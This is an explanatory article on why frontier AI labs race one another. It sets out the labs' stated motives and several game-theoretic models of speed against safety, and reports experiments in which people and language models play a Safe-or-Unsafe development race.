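# Competitive races among AI labs: why each developer advances for fear that others will

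## What makes AI development a race

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models. These frontier labs compete for customers, investors and researchers. The leaders of several have said publicly that they would prefer to go more slowly but cannot, because a rival would take the next step first. A race, in this sense, is a contest in which each developer's best speed depends on how fast it expects its rivals to go.

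Suppose a lab has finished training a model and its safety team asks for three more months of testing. The managers would like to agree, but they expect a competitor to release an equally capable model in six weeks. If that happens, the delay will give the competitor some sales without keeping anything dangerous out of the world. So they release now. The competitor's managers would also have liked to wait, but they are making the same guess about the first lab.

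At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis discussed how soon AI might surpass humans at everything. Amodei thought it might happen within a year or two, Hassabis expected it to take five to ten, and Amodei said he wished Hassabis were right. When the moderator told Amodei he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In another session, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined it. "I think so," he said, as reported in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. A month later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training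 if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were all calling for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### Three motives for going faster

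Statements like these mix at least three motives, and it matters which one is at work, because different things would relieve them.

A developer may simply want what it would gain by arriving before its rivals, such as market share, funding or strategic power. The gain may also be scientific. Hassabis told the Davos audience that he had spent his career on AI because he saw it as the ultimate tool for science. A developer that wants any of these gains has a reason to hurry even if all its rivals are careful.

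A developer may also fear what a less careful rival would do if it won. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On this view, a careful lab benefits the world by staying near the front. But every lab can believe that its rivals are the less careful ones. A lab with this belief would also move at much the same speed as one driven by plain ambition, so outsiders cannot tell from a lab's pace which motive it has.

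Developers also race because they fear commercial failure. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," Hassabis said of Google in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*. In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing as showing that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. A company in that position would have as much reason to fear a competitor with excellent safety practices as a reckless one.

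Fear of a careless rival is easily mixed with fear of losing customers. Anthropic's policy also warns that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research, which makes commercial survival a safety argument. That may well be true, but a company also has a commercial interest in believing it. One way to distinguish the two fears is to ask what would reassure the lab. Proof that every rival took proper precautions would reassure a lab that feared carelessness, while a lab afraid of losing customers would need a rule that slowed its competitors as much as itself. Neither would remove the wish to win, though a leading lab might welcome a rule that kept it ahead.

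### The conditions for a race

Motives alone do not make a race. Four conditions have to hold.

A race requires several capable developers. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some months behind, but they lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

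AI development is a race only if developers gain from being early. The sums at stake are large. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, had reportedly passed $9 billion in January 2026, according to Transformer. It reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), which put OpenAI's last valuation at $852 billion. But these sums don't show that being early is an advantage, since Anthropic is the younger company and seems to have overtaken OpenAI. The stock market offers better evidence. Some analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought that going public first could be decisive, since investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings at once.

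People worry most about the strategic gain from being first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The phrase means a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. A lab or government that believes this would see even a few months' lead as very valuable.

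For AI development to be a race, techniques must spread between labs. A lab with a ten-year lead could pause for a year of testing and lose nothing that mattered, but a four-month pause would use up a four-month lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why followers stay close. Catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward. A follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs, which engineers call distillation; in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its models. A determined state can also steal the trained parameters. On a scale of five security levels, where the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, observers generally put AI companies at two or three. However, labs now keep private some of the research they would once have published, which slows the movement of ideas between them,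 as Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* noted.

Finally, precautions must slow a lab down. If safety testing took an afternoon, or if customers paid enough extra for it, a lab could be both the fastest and the most careful. This trade-off between safety and speed makes a race in AI more worrying than a race to build a better phone, and formal models of racing centre on it by letting each team choose how much safety to give up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, newer systems replace each generation of models in half the time, so safety researchers get half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of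 risks*.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two standard models of this situation. They look similar but lead to quite different advice.

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or pace, without knowing what the other will do. Pacing means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Each cell in the tables below gives Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second, and higher payoffs are better.

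**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore Lab A's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives Lab A a better result whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both labs race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paced.

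Mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. A lab that switched to pacing alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium, since either lab could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. Exchanging promises to pace therefore achieves nothing by itself, because even a lab that fully believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own.

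Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about states, reach these same payoffs after accounting for the catastrophic risks of a race. They then argue that the winner's advantage is smaller than people assume, cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is technically correct, but a lab that is certain its rival will hold back is then indifferent between pacing and racing, and a lab with any doubt still does better by racing. Pacing becomes the better response to a rival's pacing only if racing alone has a lower payoff than mutual restraint.

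A catastrophe caused by one hurried lab might harm every developer, including the winner. A lab could easily take this risk seriously enough to prefer that all labs go slowly over being the only one to race. That changes the game, because such a lab does best by holding back if the others do.

**Assurance game**

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

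If Lab B paces, Lab A now prefers to pace too (a payoff of 4 against 3). If Lab B races, Lab A prefers to race (2 against 0). Neither choice is dominant, so Lab A's best choice depends on what it expects Lab B to do. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria.

Let *p* be the probability, in Lab A's judgement, that Lab B will pace. On average Lab A can then expect:

- from pacing: 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*
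- from racing: 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3, where *p* is the chance that the rival paces. A lab that puts this chance at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing. It should race, even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back and it would prefer that both did.

Now suppose both labs put the figure at 60 per cent. Both race, although neither is greedy or careless, and each can later cite the other's behaviour as proof that its fear was justified. Fear alone can start a race that nobody wants. Lab A may race even if it is sure that Lab B prefers restraint, because it suspects that Lab B has doubts about Lab A. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about governments when they warn that belief in an inevitable race can be self-fulfilling.

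The two-thirds threshold depends on these particular numbers and is not an estimate for the real industry, but the reasons it is high carry over. A lab that paces alone loses a lot (it gets 0 instead of 2), while the reward for trusting correctly is small (4 instead of 3). If the payoff for pacing alone rose from 0 to 1, perhaps because customers stayed loyal to a slower lab, the threshold would drop to one half.

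Having more rivals makes a lab more likely to race, because any one of them can spoil mutual pacing by racing. If a lab has four competitors and believes each has an independent 90 per cent chance of pacing, the chance that all four pace is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That is just short of the two thirds the lab needs in order to pace, so it races even though it trusts each competitor.

It is unclear whether the frontier labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Transformer described the lab heads at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would prefer to slow down and none will do it alone, but this is true of both games. They differ only in what a lab would do if it were confident that everyone else was holding back and nobody could punish it for racing. Hassabis's "I think so" does not settle this, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a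 pause that bound everyone. Slightly better evidence is that Anthropic has adopted some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, as a player in an assurance game would. But those commitments concern a situation that has not arisen, and different labs may well have different payoffs.

The remedy depends on which game the labs are playing. In an assurance game, if each lab can check that the others are pacing themselves, the fear goes away and restraint holds without enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that knows its rival is holding back still gains by racing ahead, so penalties or some other form of enforcement must change the payoffs. Amodei was describing this harder problem when he complained at Davos about the lack of an *enforceable* agreement.

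### Patent race or arms race

In both tables, each lab chooses only once. How far real labs depart from this depends on whether the contest has an end.

In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention. The first to secure the patent gets the exclusive right to it, and the others have spent their money for little or nothing. An arms race has no such finish line. Britain and Germany competed to build warships from the 1890s until 1914, and no single ship could have won that race. Each side cared about the size of its fleet relative to the other's, so each new ship gave the other side a reason to build more.

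Most of what the labs do from month to month looks like an arms race. A new model puts its maker ahead for a while, then a competitor passes it. At Davos, the moderator remarked that Google DeepMind had seemed to lag behind OpenAI a year earlier, and that the order now looked quite different. A lab in second place can still sell its model, and nobody holds an exclusive right to the basic techniques.

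AI development resembles a patent race in that it may have a finish line. The first lab to achieve recursive self-improvement would win if it pulled away so quickly that nobody could ever catch it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a contest needs such a defined goal to count as a race, and observe that there is no "GDP race". In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, citing modest government investment, the continued movement of researchers between labs and countries, and the many frontier models with open weights. By their definition, an actor is racing only if its main aim is to reach AGI before others. A lab with a different main aim can still set its speed by watching its competitors, which is enough for the two games above to apply.

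They also doubt that dominance depends on reaching a particular level of capability first. It might depend instead on the size of the lead. A developer fifteen steps ahead of everyone might dominate them, while one a single step ahead might not, however advanced its system. In that case AI development would remain an arms race at every level of capability.

There is more hope for restraint if the race has no finish line. A lab that catches its rival racing this year can then race next year. The rival knows this, so holding back can be in its interest even if each round, taken alone, is a prisoner's dilemma. A finish line removes that threat, because nobody can retaliate after a move that ends the contest. A mistaken belief in a finish line has the same effect. If a lab's managers believe that the next generation of models may decide the race, they have little reason to care how rivals would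 respond afterward.

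## A model of teams that give up safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race that does have a finish line. They wrote it for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and a journal published it in 2016. Each team in the model chooses how much safety to give up, whereas a lab in the two games above can only pace or race. Some teams are also better at building AI than others.

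### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4.

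The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster. In this example the winner chose 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI runs.

If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity is roughly the share of the prize it would lose by coming second.

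### Why the leader gives up safety

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability over the runner-up, and *s* the leader's safety level. The runner-up has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by being less careful. To make up the leader's whole advantage, it needs a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning safely is worth 1, so it expects about *s* − Δ.

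Overtaking is better for the runner-up when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore keeps its place only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by enmity. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses min(1, Δ/*e*). Armstrong and colleagues give this result, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches it again as a limiting case of a more general model.

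With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being overtaken. At 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because it would expect a payoff of almost 0.4 from doing so and only 0.3 from accepting defeat. The leader has no reason to go below 0.4, since it is already winning and would only add risk. The runner-up never wins in this equilibrium, but its threat to overtake limits how careful the winner can be.

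If teams' capabilities are random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), or 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With enmity still at 0.5, the winner's safety level at those leads is 2/3 with two teams and 1/3 with five, so the extra teams double the chance of disaster from 1/3 to 2/3.

The formulas in the paper give an average risk across all possible leads of 42 per cent for two teams and 67 per cent for five. Both are higher than the risk at the average lead, because a team with a lead above 0.5 is already completely safe and a wider lead can't reduce the risk further to offset the high risk at narrow leads.

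### What makes the race more dangerous

Extra teams add danger here because they crowd the top of the field. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

Higher enmity also increases the danger. With a lead of 1/3, the winner's safety level is 1/3 if enmity is 1, but the winner can be completely safe if enmity is 1/3 or less. Armstrong and colleagues propose reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

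Enmity measures only how much a team would dislike a rival's *safe* victory, not how much it fears that the rival will be careless. A team with no enmity would never cut safety to overtake a rival, because doing so would mean being less careful than that rival. The model supports a lagging lab's claim that it must catch up for the sake of safety only if the lab can do so without taking greater risks than the leader.

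The race is safer when skill matters more than risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, one point will often be too little to change the result. If capabilities are almost equal, a team can win by cutting safety slightly, and in the extreme case the only equilibrium is for nobody to take any precautions. The technology largely determines this balance, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches in which teams gain little from carelessness.

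Their most surprising result is that teams may be safer if they know less. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, with enmity still at 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, capabilities 0 to 1 | Five teams, capabilities 0 to 1 | Two teams, capabilities 0 to 4 | Five teams, capabilities 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
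| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Disaster risk is lowest in every column of the table when teams know no one's capability, including their own. With five teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 1, each such team has a one-in-five chance of winning. If it lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, but it also adds one percentage point of disaster risk to any victory it would have had anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of 0.4. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, since it would probably not have won otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, teams far behind no longer do this, but two teams with similar capabilities both cut their safety.

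If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. This rarely happens when capabilities range widely, and it becomes rarer with more teams, which is why the risk falls slightly from two teams to five in the 0-to-4 case. If all capabilities are public, two closely matched teams at the top are enough for a dangerous race. The paper's abstract states that more information increases the danger, but according to the body, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the range of capabilities are both low.

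In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs in 2026 know far more. They can test a competitor's model on the day it comes out, though not models the competitor hasn't released.

### Three doubtful assumptions

The assumption of a single winner fits a race to recursive self-improvement better than it fits today's market, where several labs sell powerful models at once and any of them might cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined what happens if the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's, and found that the race becomes more dangerous. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. The side that falls behind, often the less careful one, also adds its own risk.

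Each team also makes only one choice. Real labs can revise their precautions every few months, and managers might spend much more on safety if they came to believe that disaster was near. Armstrong and colleagues think that teams could move towards the equilibrium in small steps, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. But while watching one another over that time, teams might also show restraint when others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms that keep adjusting their speed can sometimes pause together.

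Finally, the model assumes that safety always slows a team down. This is least convincing for everyday failures. Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, so preventing this makes the product both safer and better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but that AI companies still neglect research on unlikely catastrophes. Buyers have little reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would strike them whichever product they bought. The assumption is therefore most plausible for the kind of disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

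### Adding luck

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states developing military technology, add luck, so the side that is behind may still win. They call how strongly a small lead affects the result "decisiveness". More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

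Luck also changes the effect of information. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a side ahead by 0.1, in a race where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, wins about 65 per cent of the time. In less decisive races it is safer for everyone to know where they stand, since a state that wrongly believes it is behind may take needless risks. They give the missile race of the 1950s as an example. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close contest and started the space race.

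These cases illustrate the mechanism, but we can't tell from them how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as the goal got nearer. If the AI race does too, making labs' capabilities public could reduce the danger early on and increase it near the end.

### More labs, more danger?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drops the assumption of a single winner. Each player decides how far to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning the prize. But catastrophe strikes everyone if the most powerful version passes an unknown threshold, so a player with tighter restrictions than its rivals can loosen them to match without adding risk. In equilibrium, all players have equally loose restrictions, even if some fear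 catastrophe much more than others. The player most eager to win determines how much restraint the group can sustain.

Polborn also finds that catastrophe is more likely with two competitors than with five. In his numerical example, the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and a 1 per cent advantage in power raises a player's chance of beating a single rival from 50 to about 57 per cent. In the best equilibrium, the risk of catastrophe is then 42 per cent with two players and 32 per cent with five. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest, so players gain less from taking a risk. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone abandons restraint completely.

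Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the number of teams because extra teams in their model narrow the leader's advantage, whereas Polborn's players are equally skilled. Polborn's result also depends on the shared threshold, which means that a fifth lab doing what four others already do adds no danger. If each lab's system could fail in its own way, a fifth lab would add another chance of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines a version in which every lab's research carries its own risk. As the number of labs grows, each may devote less of its computing power to research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

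*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms mean more danger. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that stays out will suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but in a market with few firms it can also reduce the risk, because they can then put more into both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry.

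### Releasing too early

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies when firms release AI rather than how they build it. Two firms each decide whether to release a system now or test it first and perhaps release it later. An early release wins customers, but the system may be unsafe. It also gives the other firm information about the safety of its own system, because the two systems use similar techniques and are likely to share faults. By assumption, an early release loses money on average if one ignores what happens later.

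When the risk is fairly low, the advantage of being first can lead both firms to release too early, even though they would make more money together by waiting. At a higher risk, each firm can instead hold back in the hope of learning from the other's release. At a still higher risk, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference. A rush is more likely when the firms use similar technology, because if one firm's system proves safe, its rival's is probably safe too, so it matters more which of them reached customers first.

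In some cases the two firms are in an assurance game, and each releases early only because it expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a "FOMO-driven" (fear of missing out) race to the bottom. Firms in the model can withdraw an unsafe system in the second period, so it applies better to a harmful product launch than to an irreversible loss of control over AI.

### When catastrophe stops mattering

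It seems natural to expect that a large enough danger would stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. Two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *q* the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* the leader's investment. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

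- for the leader: *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- for the follower: −(1 − *q*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two positions. Leading is better whenever *qV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose AGI is worth 100, has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and costs 10 to develop, and each player would lose 500 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and the follower expects −100, so a player would rather lead even though it expects a loss. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, but leading is still better by 70. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it raises the value AGI must have to be worth deploying on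 its own merits, but does not change the value at which players rush to deploy.

Enmity does not include the fear that a rival will be careless, and this fear makes matters worse. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 per cent chance. If the possible loss is 500, deploying first seems to reduce the player's expected loss by 500 × 0.05 = 25. That is more than the investment of 10, so the player would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Both players can hold this belief about each other, and greater fear of catastrophe then makes them more eager to deploy.

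One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the original example, the follower would have to receive about 48 per cent of AGI's value before the players would wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. Armstrong and colleagues' proposal to lower enmity is similar, since both changes make finishing second less bad.

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption, built into the follower's payoff, that if one player waits, the rival deploys at once and with the same chance of disaster. If neither deployed, both would avoid the expected loss and could use the time to make AGI safer. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each player must take the other's acceleration as given. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team that cuts safety to win makes disaster more likely, so the shared loss restrains it.

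In a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the decision before the race begins, when each side can still choose whether to accelerate. According to Tan's account, mutual restraint can then be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. The size of the catastrophe matters in their game because a player's restraint can help to prevent it.

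## Experiments with people and AI models playing a development race

Formal models assume that each player works out its best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead observed how people play. They paired online volunteers, who each played a company in a technology race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from the runner-up's willingness to cut safety in order to overtake. Players in the experiment had this option in every round.

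### The rules

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player also earns points, worth 2 pence each:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers come from a market worth 4 points, which the players divide in proportion to their speed. A Safe player then loses 1 point for its precautions. Playing Unsafe therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the rival does.

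The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it ends with a probability of 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points (£2), and tied players share the prize.

Unsafe choices also raise a player's risk of losing everything it earned in the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent cap, a player who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30 per cent risk. Only players who win or tie face this risk, so a loser keeps its points however often it chose Unsafe.

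The cap changes the game. The next table shows a player's average earnings over the whole race if neither player changes their choice.

| Player's choice / rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe / Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe / Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe / Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

With a 10 per cent cap, Unsafe is the dominant strategy, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. The 60 per cent cap produces an assurance game, in which Safe is the better choice only for a player who is at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will choose Safe. With a 90 per cent cap, the player needs to be only 3 per cent sure.

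Players can also switch between rounds, so another temptation is to choose Unsafe just once. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 60 per cent cap, that choice carries a risk of under 7 per cent and raises average earnings from 59 to 103.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often with a 90 per cent cap than with a 60 per cent cap. But after the first round, the average player chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They also expected attitudes to risk to predict players' choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. These picks did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

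The researchers added the 10 per cent cap after seeing that behaviour differed from their original predictions. With this cap, the average player chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the 60 per cent cap is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that account for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups were not closely matched, since 69 per cent of players with the 10 per cent cap were South African, compared with 23 per cent of those with the 60 per cent cap.

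### Copying the rival and falling behind

After finding support for neither hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to do what their rival had just done. In the most detailed regressions, the coefficient for a rival's last choice being Unsafe is about 0.6 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by *e*^0.6, or about 1.8. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 65 per cent chance after an Unsafe one. This estimate applies to a player whose own last choice was Safe and who is about level with the rival. Simpler regressions, which average over different situations, give a coefficient of about 0.85, which more than doubles the odds.

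The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. In one regression, each step of lead has a coefficient of about −0.3, so the odds of choosing Unsafe are about a quarter lower for a player one step ahead than for a player who is level, and about a third higher for a player one step behind. This applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and the result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.048). It is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice of the race. In the simpler regressions, players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly *more* often, perhaps because choosing Unsafe is how they got ahead.

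Patterns that researchers find only after their hypotheses have failed call for caution, because anyone who examines enough relationships will find some that look significant by chance. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* warns that an exploratory finding presented as a confirmatory one is more likely to be false. Fernández Domingos and Han clearly label their findings as exploratory and note that these findings show associations rather than causes.

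The copying result is the more credible of the two. The effect is significant in every main regression that includes it, and people often copy their partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas too. Its size is less certain, because in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe choices, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start, though a high baseline could itself result from earlier copying.

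Fear of falling behind remains a plausible hypothesis, but this experiment does not establish it. Results from other contests are mixed. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites a study of mutual funds in which the leading managers took more risk and the trailing ones took less. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would test the hypothesis better.

### Why starting Unsafe can pay

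To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies:

- *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* never change.
- *Conditionally Safe* starts Safe, then copies the rival's last choice.
- *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* starts Unsafe, then copies the rival's last choice.

The researchers first calculated what each strategy earns on average against each of the others. They then simulated a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever earns more and occasionally switch strategy at random. A strategy that earns well becomes common without anyone having to reason about the game.

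Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, had studied a similar race without the fourth strategy. In their short races, with the same speed advantage of 1.5, players would be better off if they all played Safe once the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent, but Unsafe play still takes over at risks of up to 78 per cent. With five players instead of two, that limit rises to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who ignores safety and wins. Fernández Domingos and Han added the strategy that starts Unsafe because many of their participants had started that way and then responded to their rival.

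In the new model, Always Unsafe does best with a cap of 10 per cent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe with 60 per cent and Conditionally Safe with 90 per cent. Always Safe is never stable, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, win by half a step and take almost no risk.

The model also shows how players willing to be Safe can end up in an unsafe race. If two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players meet, both start Unsafe and then copy each other until the end. Either would switch to Safe if the other did, but neither goes first.

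The model's numerical predictions are poor unless the researchers adjust it. At its standard settings, simulated players choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time under the three caps, whereas people chose it 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the human results by making the simulated players less responsive to earnings and more likely to switch at random. Since they chose these settings to fit the data, the better fit is not independent evidence for the model.

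### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves, with 60 players per model. Each copy received the rules and the state of the race in a prompt and chose before learning its rival's choice. The table covers the first five rounds. Its last column gives the factor that contributed most to a statistical model trained to predict each group's later choices.

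| Players | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Rival's last choice (a stand-in for the risk cap) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
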